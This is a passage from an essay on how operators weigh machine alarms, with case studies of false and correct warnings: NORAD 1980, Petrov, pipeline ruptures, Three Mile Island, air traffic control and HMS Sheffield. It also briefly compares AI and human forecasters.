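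This is the same calculation as for the leak, with much larger stakes. Starting the engines on a false warning wasted some fuel and a night's sleep, and the crews could switch them off again, so even a very small probability of attack justified it. Launching nuclear weapons on a false warning would have been catastrophic and irreversible, so it required a far higher probability. The same officers could therefore reasonably start the engines while thinking it absurd to launch.

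The officers did not end the alert as soon as they judged it false. At 2:49, when everyone thought the data false, the Pentagon's duty officer called a more senior conference, which Hart and Goldwater described as a way of ending the incident and making sure that everyone knew there was no threat. In the Pacific, however, a command aircraft took off because the conference had begun. The alert lasted 33 minutes. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, is more critical than the senators were. It finds no reasonable explanation for the senior conference and argues that the officers gave too much weight to a display that the sensors contradicted, partly because their checklists had no step for a display they did not trust.

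On 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to reproduce the fault, the false warnings returned and the bomber crews started their engines again. The criticism is harder to answer here because the display had shown hundreds of missiles that did not exist three days earlier, which made a second warning from it much weaker evidence than the first. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. Strategic Air Command also changed its instructions to require the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, had circulated a fact sheet on 5 June that described an interim measure. Until a review of the whole system was complete, the command posts would be able to overrule a false display by voice over a secure telephone link.

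The officers deserve only limited credit for being right. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 occasions between January 1979 and June 1980 when the command posts conferred about a possible threat to North America. None was an attack, so someone who answered "false alarm" every time without checking the sensors would have had a perfect record. The value of the checks depended on whether they would have revealed a real attack, which no false warning could test. The senators wondered whether the controllers could have coped with a real attack that began with a burst of erroneous data.

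On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine as part of a training exercise. The warning system detected the launches correctly but misjudged the course of one missile, which GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes as appearing to lead to the United States. An officer who dismissed the whole warning would have been right that there was no attack, but would also have rejected a correct report of a launch.

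### Stanislav Petrov

The best-known case of an operator correctly disbelieving a machine is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty at the bunker south of Moscow that monitored the Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. In under five minutes, Petrov decided the reports were false and told his superiors so.

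Stanislav Petrov gave his reasons for judging the missile warning false in The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999). His training had taught him that an American attack would be massive, and he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. Soviet ground radars had detected nothing. He had worked with the satellite system from the start and considered it "raw" because the authorities had rushed it into service. He also said the decision was partly a guess.

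The number of missiles was his strongest evidence that the alarm was false. A fault could easily produce a report of five launches, but as he understood American plans, a real attack would almost never involve so few. This reasoning depended on his being right about those plans. Soviet leaders also feared a smaller strike aimed at the leadership and its communications, and a low missile count would have been a less reliable sign of a false alarm in that case.

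The radars gave Petrov little evidence about whether the attack was real, because they could not see beyond the horizon. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) estimates that they could give at most 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. A missile launched from Montana would therefore have stayed out of their view for roughly the first 15 minutes. When Petrov decided, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not missiles had been launched, so the lack of a radar detection had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* mentions another group of specialists watching the American missile fields, who told him that they had registered no launches. That may have been a better check, though it is unclear how independent their equipment was of the computer's.

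The later reported launches also added little evidence to the first. Forden and his co-authors think that high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, and that each new "launch" was a reflection from another cloud. If so, all five reports had the same cause. The Soviet Union apparently began using a second satellite the following year to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle. The sun could not dazzle both satellites at once, so the second provided the independent check that Petrov had lacked.

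It is unknown what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the warning, though popular accounts often credit him with preventing a nuclear war. His judgement was correct and took courage, but he did not control any missiles. The system had already alerted the general staff automatically, and several levels of command stood between his bunker and a decision to retaliate. Soviet forces were also organised mainly to strike back after an attack had landed.

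### Election-night computers after 1952

If Arthur Draper had kept his promise to believe the machine next time, he would have been wrong in 1960. Early on that election night, the computer CBS was using gave odds of 100 to 1 on Richard Nixon, who lost narrowly to John F. Kennedy. UNIVAC's correct but unaired forecast in 1952 had also given odds of at least 100 to 1, so very long odds on an early count were not enough reason to believe a forecast.

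The television networks made a more serious mistake in Florida in 2000. Shortly before 8 p.m. Eastern time they projected that Al Gore had won the state, and withdrew the projection about two hours later. After 2 a.m. they projected that George W. Bush had won Florida and with it the presidency, then withdrew that as well. After weeks of recounts and litigation, Bush's official margin was 537 votes.

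On election night in 2000, the television networks made the same projections for Florida within minutes of one another. Their agreement was weak evidence, because they shared exit polls and vote counts from a single service, Voter News Service, and were watching one another. Before they projected that Bush had won, a faulty report from Volusia County had taken more than 16,000 votes off Gore's total. The Associated Press kept its own count, which showed a closer race, and did not call the state for Bush. That count was the closest thing to an independent check that night, and the networks could have looked at it.

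### Reliability figures go out of date

A likelihood ratio describes a particular machine at a particular time, and it can change without any sign in the control room. If the leak detector's owner replaces its software and false alarms fall from 1% of leak-free hours to 0.1%, the probability of a leak after an alarm rises to 8.7%. An operator who still uses the old false-alarm rate will put it at 0.9%. If the sensor deteriorates instead and false alarms rise to 10%, the probability drops to 0.095%, just below the threshold for a shutdown when L is 1,000 times C.

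The missile-warning system's false-alarm record, for example, went out of date. In March 1978, Brzezinski told Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that the system had given seven false alarms since 1960, the last in December 1976. That is about one every two and a half years. It then gave four between 9 November 1979 and 6 June 1980. The two counts may not use the same definition of a false alarm, but there is a good reason why the old rate stopped applying. NORAD had brought a new computer system into operation in 1979, so the seven earlier alarms came largely from different equipment.

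Brown drew the right conclusion in June 1980, when he told Carter that the latest failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He was also determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one. An operator has to trust a machine less after it fails, but must also be ready to trust it more again once somebody has found and repaired the fault.

AI forecasting has changed in the other direction, and faster. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions about future events. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Their lead fell to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 by summer, as Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A gap that small could easily be due to chance.

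| Comparison | Professionals' lead, points per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

Until the middle of 2025, these results gave no sign that the bots were catching up. Someone who had followed them for a year would have had good reason to side with the professionals when the bots disagreed with them, but by spring 2026 that reason had become much weaker. Each comparison used new questions and different bots, so the figures don't track a single system's progress. The professionals also answered only about a hundred questions in each of the two comparisons for which Metaculus and its spring 2026 report give the number. But in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*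 reported a similar result on a second benchmark, which compared AI systems with people who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting contests.

Experts disagreed about when AI would match the top forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* contrasts the statistician Nate Silver, who expected it to take 10 to 15 years, with the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. In 2025, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that this had probably been true at the time but no longer was.

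A current figure must also be for the system the operator is using. The professionals' tie in summer 2026 was with a team of the ten best bots. When Wilson combined all 274 bots in the tournament into one team, the professionals beat it by 12 points per question. Four of the ten professionals also finished ahead of every individual bot.

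## Correct alarms explained away: pipelines and Three Mile Island

Operators usually respond to an alarm by looking for a cause, and rarely calculate the probability that the alarm is real. If a familiar, harmless cause fits the readings, they often settle on it. This is dangerous when a serious fault would produce nearly the same readings. Each further alarm is then about equally likely under either cause, so it should leave the operators as unsure as before, but they may count it as more evidence for the harmless one. Operators of three American oil pipelines and the Three Mile Island nuclear plant explained away correct outputs in this way.

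### Enbridge Line 6B

Line 6B carried heavy crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, across Michigan to Sarnia, Ontario. Its owner, Enbridge, ran it from a control centre in Edmonton, Alberta. On 25 July 2010 the pipe split open in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan, and the control-centre staff took more than 17 hours to find out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed those hours from control-room recordings, alarm records and interviews. This account follows its report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

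Enbridge's leak alarms came from software called the Material Balance System. It relied on the principle that oil entering a section of pipe should come out at the other end, allowing for changes in how much the pipe holds. The software used live readings of pressure, flow, temperature and density in a model of the pipeline to calculate the expected flow, then compared this with the flow meter readings. If the difference passed a threshold, an alarm sounded. There were 5-minute, 20-minute and 2-hour alarms, and the 5-minute alarm indicated the largest leak.

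The model assumed a pipe full of liquid. If the pressure somewhere falls low enough for the oil to vaporise, a bubble of vapour forms and breaks the column of oil, which operators call column separation. It usually happens on high ground, where the pressure is lowest. Oil pumped into the line then fills the gap instead of coming out at the far end, so the software detects an imbalance although no oil has escaped. Operators correct this by raising the pressure, often by pumping harder, until the bubble collapses.

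A rupture also lowers the pressure and leaves a void in the pipe, so the software shows column separation then too. The signs of column separation at Marshall may therefore have been genuine, but they were no evidence against a rupture. A rupture calls for the opposite response to column separation in an intact pipe, because pumping harder closes a vapour bubble but pushes more oil out of a hole.

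### A rupture in the middle of a shutdown

At 5:55 p.m. Eastern time the operator began a planned ten-hour shutdown, stopping the pumps one station after another. The pipe failed at 5:58, just downstream of the Marshall pump station. The station shut down automatically and three alarms appeared, all within the same few seconds that the operator was stopping that station himself. Eight more alarms followed by 6:03, including a 5-minute leak alarm.

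The shutdown seemed to explain all of this. Pressures fall and swing when pumps stop, and the staff knew that leak alarms sometimes sounded during shutdowns and startups. At 6:05 the analyst responsible for interpreting leak alarms told the operator that the cause was column separation. Within minutes the leak alarm cleared. These alarms always clear after a shutdown, because the software compares flows and the oil has stopped flowing. But once this one cleared, both operators at the desk stopped worrying about the low pressure at Marshall, which stayed at zero all night.

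The night-shift analyst in Edmonton told investigators that column separation accounted for three of every five calls he received. On Line 6B, however, it was rare. Enbridge's records showed no column-separation alarms on the line before July 2009, when the company restricted the pressure at Marshall, and only three afterwards, in October 2009 and in April and June 2010. All three involved a terminal at Marysville, much further along the line. The land around Marshall is fairly flat, which makes column separation less likely there.

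The staff were therefore relying on the control centre's general experience, which fitted this stretch of pipe badly. Ruptures were even rarer, though, and few of the staff on duty had ever dealt with one. They practised leaks once a year on a simulator that did not include the leak software's alarms. The NTSB thought it natural for them to assume column separation at first. That seems fair given what they knew at 6:05, but the evidence of a rupture was much stronger by the next morning.

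### The two restarts

The night operator and one of his shift leads both said they did not learn about the evening's alarms at the handover. The operator knew that the Niles station, upstream of Marshall, was closed for a pipe inspection, so he expected a difficult start with low pressures.

He started the pumps at 4:04 a.m., and the first leak alarm sounded at 4:12. The night analyst again diagnosed column separation. He then noticed that the software was using the wrong pressures for Niles because valves there were closed. This fault was real, and it gave the staff another harmless explanation for the alarms.

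Enbridge required operators to shut a line down if they could not explain abnormal pressures or flows within ten minutes. The company had adopted this rule after a 1991 rupture at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, which spilled 1.7 million gallons. Its controllers had blamed column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour. The rule was meant to prevent the same mistake, which the night shift was now making.

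After ten minutes, the pressure downstream of Marshall was still below 1 pound per square inch (psi), but a shift lead and the analyst told the operator to keep pumping. Another operator pointed out a draft procedure for starting a line with *known* column separation, which the company had sent round for comment in May. Under the draft, staff estimated how long the line would take to fill, and the ten minutes began only after that time had passed. Staff had used it once before, on a line they had deliberately drained. At Marshall nobody knew whether column separation was the cause of the low pressure, and the ten-minute rule was meant to make staff question that. The draft also required the estimate before the pumps started, but the shift lead made his while they were running. One operator told investigators that staff were already used to exceeding the ten minutes.

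If the line was only partly empty, as the staff believed, the pressure should have recovered within the shift lead's estimate of about 20 minutes. It never rose above 3 psi. By about 5:00 the operator was pumping in oil at roughly 396,000 gallons an hour, while Sarnia had received 71,062 gallons since the start. Under another Enbridge procedure, operators were to treat a gap of more than 10% as a confirmed leak. The shift lead had the line shut down at 5:03, but he and his colleagues still attributed the low pressure to a partly empty line.

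The operator himself had doubts, and during the first restart he told the Sarnia terminal operator that either the line had drained out or "I'm leaking". Control-room operators had the authority to stop the flow without fear of punishment, but in practice everyone deferred to the analyst. At 6:35 a shift lead telephoned the on-call supervisor, who said they could either treat the alarms as a leak, or treat them as column separation and try again. When the shift lead asked the analyst whether the alarm was valid, the analyst called it "false" because the software was unreliable when column separation was present.

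That answer treated an unreliable alarm as a false one. An unreliable alarm gives little information either way, so it cannot show that there is no leak. The analysts' instructions were to report that the software was unreliable and leave the decision about starting the line to the operator. They did not use the word "false". The zero pressure at Marshall and the missing oil were also evidence of a leak, independent of the software's diagnosis. The supervisor still approved a second attempt.

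The Sarnia operator could watch the line on his own display, and he reacted with disbelief when he heard at 7:09 that Edmonton was going to start it again. He later told investigators that he had warned both shift leads and the analyst that morning about a possible leak, but that the analyst dismissed the concern and he was too busy with other problems to pursue it. The second run lasted from 7:20 to 7:52 and set off many more alarms, while the pressure downstream of Marshall stayed below about 4 psi. Afterwards, before his shift ended, the night operator told him that it looked like a leak and that "Something about this feels wrong."

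The two restarts pumped 683,436 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the 843,444 gallons that escaped.

### Seventeen hours without a call

The day shift came closer to recognizing the rupture. The new operator questioned the missing volume, looked back through the records and found a large drop in pressure at Marshall during the previous evening's shutdown. He told his shift lead. At 10:16 another shift lead asked the regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the pipe. The manager didn't think so. He suspected the computer or the instruments, and pointed out that nobody had phoned, saying "if it's a rupture someone's going to notice that". He had no objection to Edmonton starting the line a third time.

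Residents had been ringing 911 about a strong smell since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters searched for a gas leak and found nothing, but their detector was unlikely to register oil unless it was very close. After that, dispatchers told callers that the fire department had already investigated. Because residents rang 911 instead of Enbridge, the lack of calls to the company was poor evidence against a rupture.

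At 11:17 a.m. a worker from a local gas and electricity company called to say oil was getting into the creek. Enbridge closed the valves on either side of the break within minutes. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and by 2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

### San Pedro Bay

Eleven years later, controllers off the coast of California received an alarm that correctly indicated a leak but gave the wrong location. Their pipeline ran 17 miles along the seabed from an oil platform called Elly to a pump station in Long Beach. In January 2021, two container ships had dragged their anchors across it in a storm. The damaged pipe later cracked through, and the first leak alarm sounded at 4:10 p.m. on 1 October. Beta Offshore, the operator, stopped pumping for the last time about 14 hours later. According to the NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater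 Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024), the leak released about 588 barrels (25,000 gallons) of oil and caused $160 million of damage.

The controllers had two harmless explanations for the alarms. A fault in a tank that separated water from the oil had filled the line with a mixture that was about half water, instead of the usual 0.5%. They had repaired the fault about ten minutes before the first alarm. The radio link between platform and shore had also been failing all day and setting off its own alarms. The day controller took the leak alarm for another lost connection, because "it happens to us all the time". The NTSB later reviewed the alarm records and found no correlation between lost connections and leak alarms.

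The system also located the leak at "Mile 0", the platform itself. It calculated positions from two pressure meters about 17 miles apart, and according to Beta's own spill plan, the error grew quickly as leaks got smaller. The crew inspected the platform and found no oil, which strengthened their belief that the alarms were false.

| Alarm | Time | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4:10 p.m. | Ran the pump for another hour, then let the line settle for half an hour |
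| 2 | 5:52 p.m. | Stopped the pump and inspected the platform |
| 3 | 7:15 p.m. | Called in the pipeline superintendent, who rebooted the leak detection system |
| 4 | 8:39 p.m. | Stopped the pump, then restarted using a different flow meter |
| 5 | 9:23 p.m. | Found no fault in the platform's meters or valves and restarted |
| 6 | 10:01 p.m. | Stopped the pump after half an hour and restarted it at 11:15 |
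| 7 | 11:30 p.m. | Compared the volumes at each end by hand, then sent out a boat |
| 8 | 5:28 a.m. | Stopped the pump at 6:04 and asked for a search in daylight |

Most of these steps were attempts to find a fault in the equipment. The comparison by hand was a better test. For two hours after midnight, the crew read the flow meters at both ends of the line and found that 16 to 20 barrels an hour were missing. A fault in the leak software or the radio link could not easily have explained the loss, although a bad meter still might have.

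The controllers stopped the pump and sent a boat along the route. Its crew searched in the dark with a spotlight and flashlights, and tried to smell oil. By 5:10 the crew had found nothing, and a minute later the controllers restarted the pump. They gave the search too much weight, since a small boat could easily miss an oil slick at night. At 8:09, in daylight, the same boat found a sheen a mile and a half long.

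A ship's crew reported a slick to the Coast Guard at 6:30 p.m., between the second and third alarms, and a satellite image taken at 6:58 showed what looked like oil. The national centre that receives spill reports did not tell Beta and was not required to. A controller said he first heard of the sheen at about 8:00 or 8:15 the next morning, according to PHMSA (2023), the federal pipeline regulator.

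Beta's parent company, Amplify Energy, blamed the leak detection system. Its statement argued that the system was not working as designed and had repeatedly signalled a leak at the platform, where there was none, while the real leak was more than four miles away. Nobody had told the company about the anchors, and it insisted that the crew would have shut the line down immediately if they had known oil was in the water.

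The wrong position helps explain what the crew did, and the NTSB listed it among the causes of their mistake, but it is a weaker justification for restarting the pump. Beta's written procedure, in bold red letters, was to shut the pipeline down if the system indicated a leak, and this applied wherever the leak was. The alarm was right that there was a leak, so each restart was a wrongful override. The NTSB put most of the blame on training. The controllers had received no formal instruction to help them fully understand the leak detection system, and Beta could not produce records of annual emergency shutdown drills for the previous five years.

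### Main Pass

On the evening of 15 November 2023, movement of the seabed broke the seal on a fitting in the Main Pass pipeline, off Louisiana, and about 1.1 million gallons of oil escaped. The controllers had no leak alarm to dismiss, because their system showed how much oil was entering and leaving the line but did not alert anyone when the figures diverged.

*NTSB says company failed to shut down oil pipeline for nearly 13 hours* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that the controller noticed a change in pressure about 45 minutes after starting work at 6 p.m. Less oil was coming out than was going in, and by about 12:30 a.m. none was coming out. The controller said that his supervisor had recommended against a shutdown as the pressure fell. Even when no oil was coming out, he and his colleagues attributed the data to equipment trouble. The day shift noticed the trend and began shutting the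 line down at about 6:30 a.m., finishing by 9:00.

The length of the delay depends on which events mark its start and end. The NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release*, named after the pipeline's owner, says the data indicated a leak for more than 11 hours. The news report's figure of "nearly 13 hours" does not match the times it lists, which give just under 12 hours to the start of the shutdown and about 14 hours to its completion.

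The NTSB links this spill to the other two. In all three, controllers saw signs of something abnormal but failed to shut the pipeline down because they misread the data or doubted its accuracy. The agency adds that leak detection tools reduce this uncertainty, and Third Coast has since added a leak alarm and begun installing detection software. An alarm might well have helped at Main Pass. But Enbridge and Beta already had leak detection software, and their staff kept looking for reasons to disbelieve its many correct alarms.

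Main Pass also shows that this kind of disbelief does not require a long run of false leak alarms. The controllers there had only readings to go on, and a broken instrument could explain any reading, even a flow of zero.

### Three Mile Island: the thermocouples

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours. A misleading instrument reading led the operators to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. The upper part of the core boiled dry, and about half of the fuel eventually melted.

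The reactor had 52 thermocouples, or electrical thermometers, just above the fuel. That morning the plant's computer printed question marks for many of them, because its programmers had set it to print temperatures only up to 700°F. The station manager, Gary Miller, asked an instrument engineer, Ivan Porter, to investigate. Technicians went to the room below and measured the signals directly from the wires, bypassing the computer. Some of the first readings were around 200°F and others were above 2,000°F.

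Porter told Miller that he did not trust the readings, and Miller gave them little weight. The technicians then measured most of the remaining thermocouples and found many more very high temperatures, but these seem not to have influenced the people in charge.

Porter had reasons to doubt the readings. The plant used the thermocouples to monitor the core in normal running, and its emergency procedures did not rely on them. Readings taken a few feet apart differed by nearly 2,000 degrees, which suggested broken instruments. But a partly dry core could also have produced very uneven temperatures, and enough heat will destroy a thermocouple. Broken thermocouples therefore did not rule out a badly overheated core, much as column separation at Marshall did not rule out a rupture.

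### Three Mile Island: the pressure spike

Meanwhile, hot metal around the fuel had reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which escaped into the containment building, the thick concrete shell around the reactor. The hydrogen burned at about 1:50 p.m. Pressure in the building jumped to 28 psi, then quickly fell. People in the control room heard a thud, and water sprays inside the building came on automatically.

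Staff attributed the noise to a ventilation damper slamming shut and the spike to an electrical fault, and operators turned the sprays off after a few minutes. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the significance of the spike went unrecognised until late the next day.

Who understood the pressure spike on the day remains disputed. Two shift supervisors, Brian Mehler and Joseph Chwastyk, later testified that they had recognised that the pressure was real. Chwastyk said he had told Miller about his suspicions, but Miller said he had thought the spike was electrical. Some witnesses also remembered an instruction not to start some electrical equipment in case it sparked, which would make little sense unless somebody suspected hydrogen. But Herman Dieckamp, the president of the plant's parent company, told Congress in May 1979 that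 there was no evidence that anyone had interpreted the spike at the time as a sign of core damage.

In 1981, Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigators concluded that the plant's managers had not intentionally withheld information, but staff of a House of Representatives committee concluded that the managers had failed to pass on information they understood to be serious.

The testimony is hard to weigh because witnesses gave much of it long afterwards. Within days the whole country was hearing about hydrogen at Three Mile Island, so a witness who remembered a warning about sparks could have been remembering one from those later days. A supervisor might also have known that the pressure was real without connecting it to hydrogen, or suspected hydrogen without realising how badly the core was damaged. If the managers did understand and kept quiet, the failure was mainly that they withheld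 information, not that they disbelieved it.

### Observations that could have settled the question

At Marshall, someone standing beside the pipe could have told a rupture from a vapour bubble at once. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone in the control centre had sought information from people in the area, and no one suggested sending someone until more than 16 hours after the rupture. The staff could also have checked their explanation from their desks, using maps of the pipeline's elevation, which showed that Marshall was an unlikely place for column separation, and the alarm history, which showed that it was rare on the line. The operators on the first two shifts did not look at either before accepting the analysts' diagnosis.

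The San Pedro Bay crew made the decisive comparison about eight hours after the first alarm, and it indicated a leak. They then rejected that result on the basis of a much poorer test. At Main Pass, the question was whether oil had stopped arriving or a meter had failed. Someone at the receiving end could probably have found out by checking a second meter or a tank level. Neither the NTSB's summary nor the Associated Press mentions anyone doing so.

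The best check on the thermocouples was the temperature in the pipes carrying coolant out of the reactor. Water boils at a temperature fixed by its pressure, and steam can become hotter than that only where no liquid water is left to boil. Separate instruments showed that the coolant in those pipes was well above its boiling point, so part of the core was probably uncovered. Victor Stello, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission official following the accident from Maryland, drew that conclusion in the afternoon from readings that had been available in the control room since the morning, and raised it with the plant.

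The evidence about the pressure spike was even more immediate, because the sprays had already come on and nobody had to look for confirmation. The sprays were designed to start only when more than one pressure sensor detected high pressure, so a single electrical fault was an unlikely cause. Mehler said this was how he had known the pressure was real.

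## Correct alarms ignored after many false ones

Enbridge's analysts were used to harmless alarms, which helps explain why they dismissed the correct ones from Marshall. People who have heard many false alarms tend to respond to later alarms more slowly or less often. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

Some of this discounting is sound. If one in ten of a detector's past alarms was real, an operator should expect about one in ten of its next alarms to be real, as long as the detector and the conditions have not changed. The discount is a mistake when people carry it over from another system or situation, as Enbridge's staff did that night.

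### False warnings in the laboratory

The Israeli psychologist Breznitz studied in the laboratory how false alarms weaken people's reactions to later ones, and published the results as a book in 1984. He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled it, threatened them again and measured how much less they reacted the second time. The early experiments measured only fear, but later ones also let volunteers protect themselves. In one design, three successive warnings led up to the shock over three minutes, and volunteers could act at any point before it. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began, so a person who dismisses the first warning may well dismiss the later ones too.

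What operators do matters much more than how afraid they are, and Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect on Alarm Responses*, measured responses directly. He had 138 students work on computer tasks while alarms interrupted them. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true, and their urgency was low, medium or high. About 90% of the students matched their response rate roughly to the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so answered either all the alarms or none. Urgency and the difficulty of the main task had modest effects on the response rate. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, brought the finding to a wider readership.

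Probability matching shows that people learn roughly how reliable an alarm is, but it is a poor policy. If 100 alarms sound, 25 of them are real, and nobody can tell which, a person who matches answers 25 at random. On average, that person catches about 6 of the real alarms and misses the other 19.

| Share of alarms that are real | Match the share | Answer every alarm | Ignore every alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
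| 25% | 62.5 right decisions, 19 real alarms missed | 25 right, none missed | 75 right, 25 missed |
| 50% | 50 right, 25 missed | 50 right, none missed | 50 right, 50 missed |
| 75% | 62.5 right, 19 missed | 75 right, none missed | 25 right, 75 missed |

If missing a real alarm and answering a false one are equally harmful, either answering every alarm or answering none works at least as well as matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real. If missing a real alarm is much worse, as with most safety alarms, the best policy is to answer every alarm, even when only a quarter are real. The students who matched may therefore have judged the alarms' reliability correctly and still responded badly. Matching makes more sense if some alarms look more credible than others, because a person can then choose which ones to answer.

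People ignore alarms partly because they have no practical way to tell which ones are valid. In later laboratory experiments, most participants left many alarms unanswered when half or fewer were valid. They ignored far fewer when they could check whether each alarm was valid, even if checking took effort, although their other workload still affected how they responded.

The low-reliability conditions in these experiments are realistic. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even a very sensitive detector with a strict threshold often gives mostly false warnings.

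### False alarms compared with misses

Operators can lose trust in a machine when it misses real events as well as when it raises false alarms. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which in this narrower sense means getting on with other work while it is silent. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance, because operators who have seen the alarm miss an event will start checking the raw data.

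Experiments partly support this. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) asked student pilots to perform a tracking task, similar to controlling an aircraft, while a cockpit display warned them of other traffic. As the display gave more false alerts, the students complied with it less but tracked better. The cry-wolf effect had this benefit because ignoring a poor alarm freed their attention for tracking.

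Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared false alarms with misses in a 2007 experiment in which 32 students did a tracking task while monitoring a system for faults. An aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. Misses seemed to reduce only reliance, while false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, as if the students had decided the aid was generally no good. A false alarm is also easier to notice than a miss, which an operator may never discover, because it interrupts the operator, who then finds nothing wrong.

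Alarms that miss events also cause problems. In another laboratory study, people with an alarm that missed some events monitored better than people with no alarm, even when the alarm was right only about 69% of the time. But at that accuracy they had to watch more closely and did relatively worse at a second task. These experiments don't show that false alarms are worse than misses in practice, because nobody's life depended on the alarms.

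### Real alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic control is a good test of whether the laboratory effect carries over to real work, because controllers receive many false alerts and recordings show what happened next. Their software raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close, and an altitude warning when one is too low. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that nuisances made up 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of altitude warnings at American centres handling aircraft between airports, and 44% of conflict alerts at facilities handling aircraft near airports. They based these estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded, so they could have counted wrongly ignored alerts as nuisances.

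Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for the cry-wolf effect. They used radar tracks to classify 497 conflict alerts as true or false, and found that 47% were false. They then checked whether an aircraft had changed course or height in response, how quickly, and whether the two aircraft had come closer than the rules allow. Laboratory results suggested that controllers at facilities with more false alerts would ignore more of the true ones or respond to them later. They did neither, and the aircraft did not lose their required separation more often.

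The main reason seems to be that controllers did not depend on the alerts. They were watching the same aircraft on their screens and often acted before the alert sounded. Most students in a laboratory know only that a tone has sounded, while a controller can check the alert against the aircraft on the screen. The study compared facilities that may have differed in other ways, and its radar tracks could not show what controllers believed. It is still strong evidence that a high false-alarm rate does not by itself make professionals ignore true alarms. It is much weaker evidence about a night-shift operator who can see a pipeline only through its instruments.

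Over 11 months, a system in West Africa produced 315 conflict alerts, and experts who reviewed them judged 313 (99.4%) false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). A controller who assumed an alert was false would have been right nearly every time.

The greater danger there may have been that controllers would disregard other warnings too. The full paper, *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms*, describes how this could happen when designers give conflict alerts the same sound as other alarms, such as the altitude warning. Controllers who ignore the sound have learned correctly that conflict alerts are unreliable, but the same habit may be badly wrong for an altitude warning.

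### HMS Sheffield

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine Super Étendard jets flew low towards the British fleet and fired two Exocet missiles. One hit the destroyer HMS *Sheffield*, killing 20 of the crew. Two other British ships had detected signs of the attack in time to give warning, but officers dismissed the first detection and doubted the second.

The fleet had seen many false signs of such an attack. Nick Batho, *Sheffield*'s air defence officer, recalled in 2006 that over several days the ships had repeatedly reported Super Étendard radar, and that each time the signal had come from the fleet's own Sea Harriers. STRASAM's *The Attack on HMS Sheffield in the Falklands War*, which compiles Batho's statements, cautions that 24 years may have affected his memory. *The Falklands War Part 9* (2018), from the naval history blog Naval Gazing, attributes other false alarms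 to the close resemblance between the radars of the Super Étendard and the Mirage III, another Argentine aircraft, and to atmospheric conditions that day, which were creating false radar tracks, some quite realistic.

The aircraft carrier HMS *Invincible* made the first detection about 13 minutes before the missile struck, according to a minister's written answer in Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament. The carrier's radar picked up a contact about 180 miles away that was consistent with the Argentine aircraft. Officers judged it spurious because there had been so many spurious contacts in the previous few days and there was no other sign of an attack.

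About seven minutes later, the destroyer HMS *Glasgow* picked up the jets' radar transmissions and warned the fleet. It then detected the two aircraft on its own radar and reported them too. Its crew went to action stations and fired chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar. On *Invincible*, the officer coordinating air defence treated *Glasgow*'s reports as further false contacts. *Sheffield* did not go to action stations, although it had five minutes' warning according to the 2000 answer.

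According to the blog, the British official history attributes the decision on *Invincible* mainly to the lack of a second contact. Asking for confirmation was reasonable after so many false reports. *Sheffield* was the obvious ship to provide it, but its satellite transmitter was on and interfered with the receiver that could have detected the jets' radar. Its failure to confirm *Glasgow*'s report was therefore not evidence that the report was wrong.

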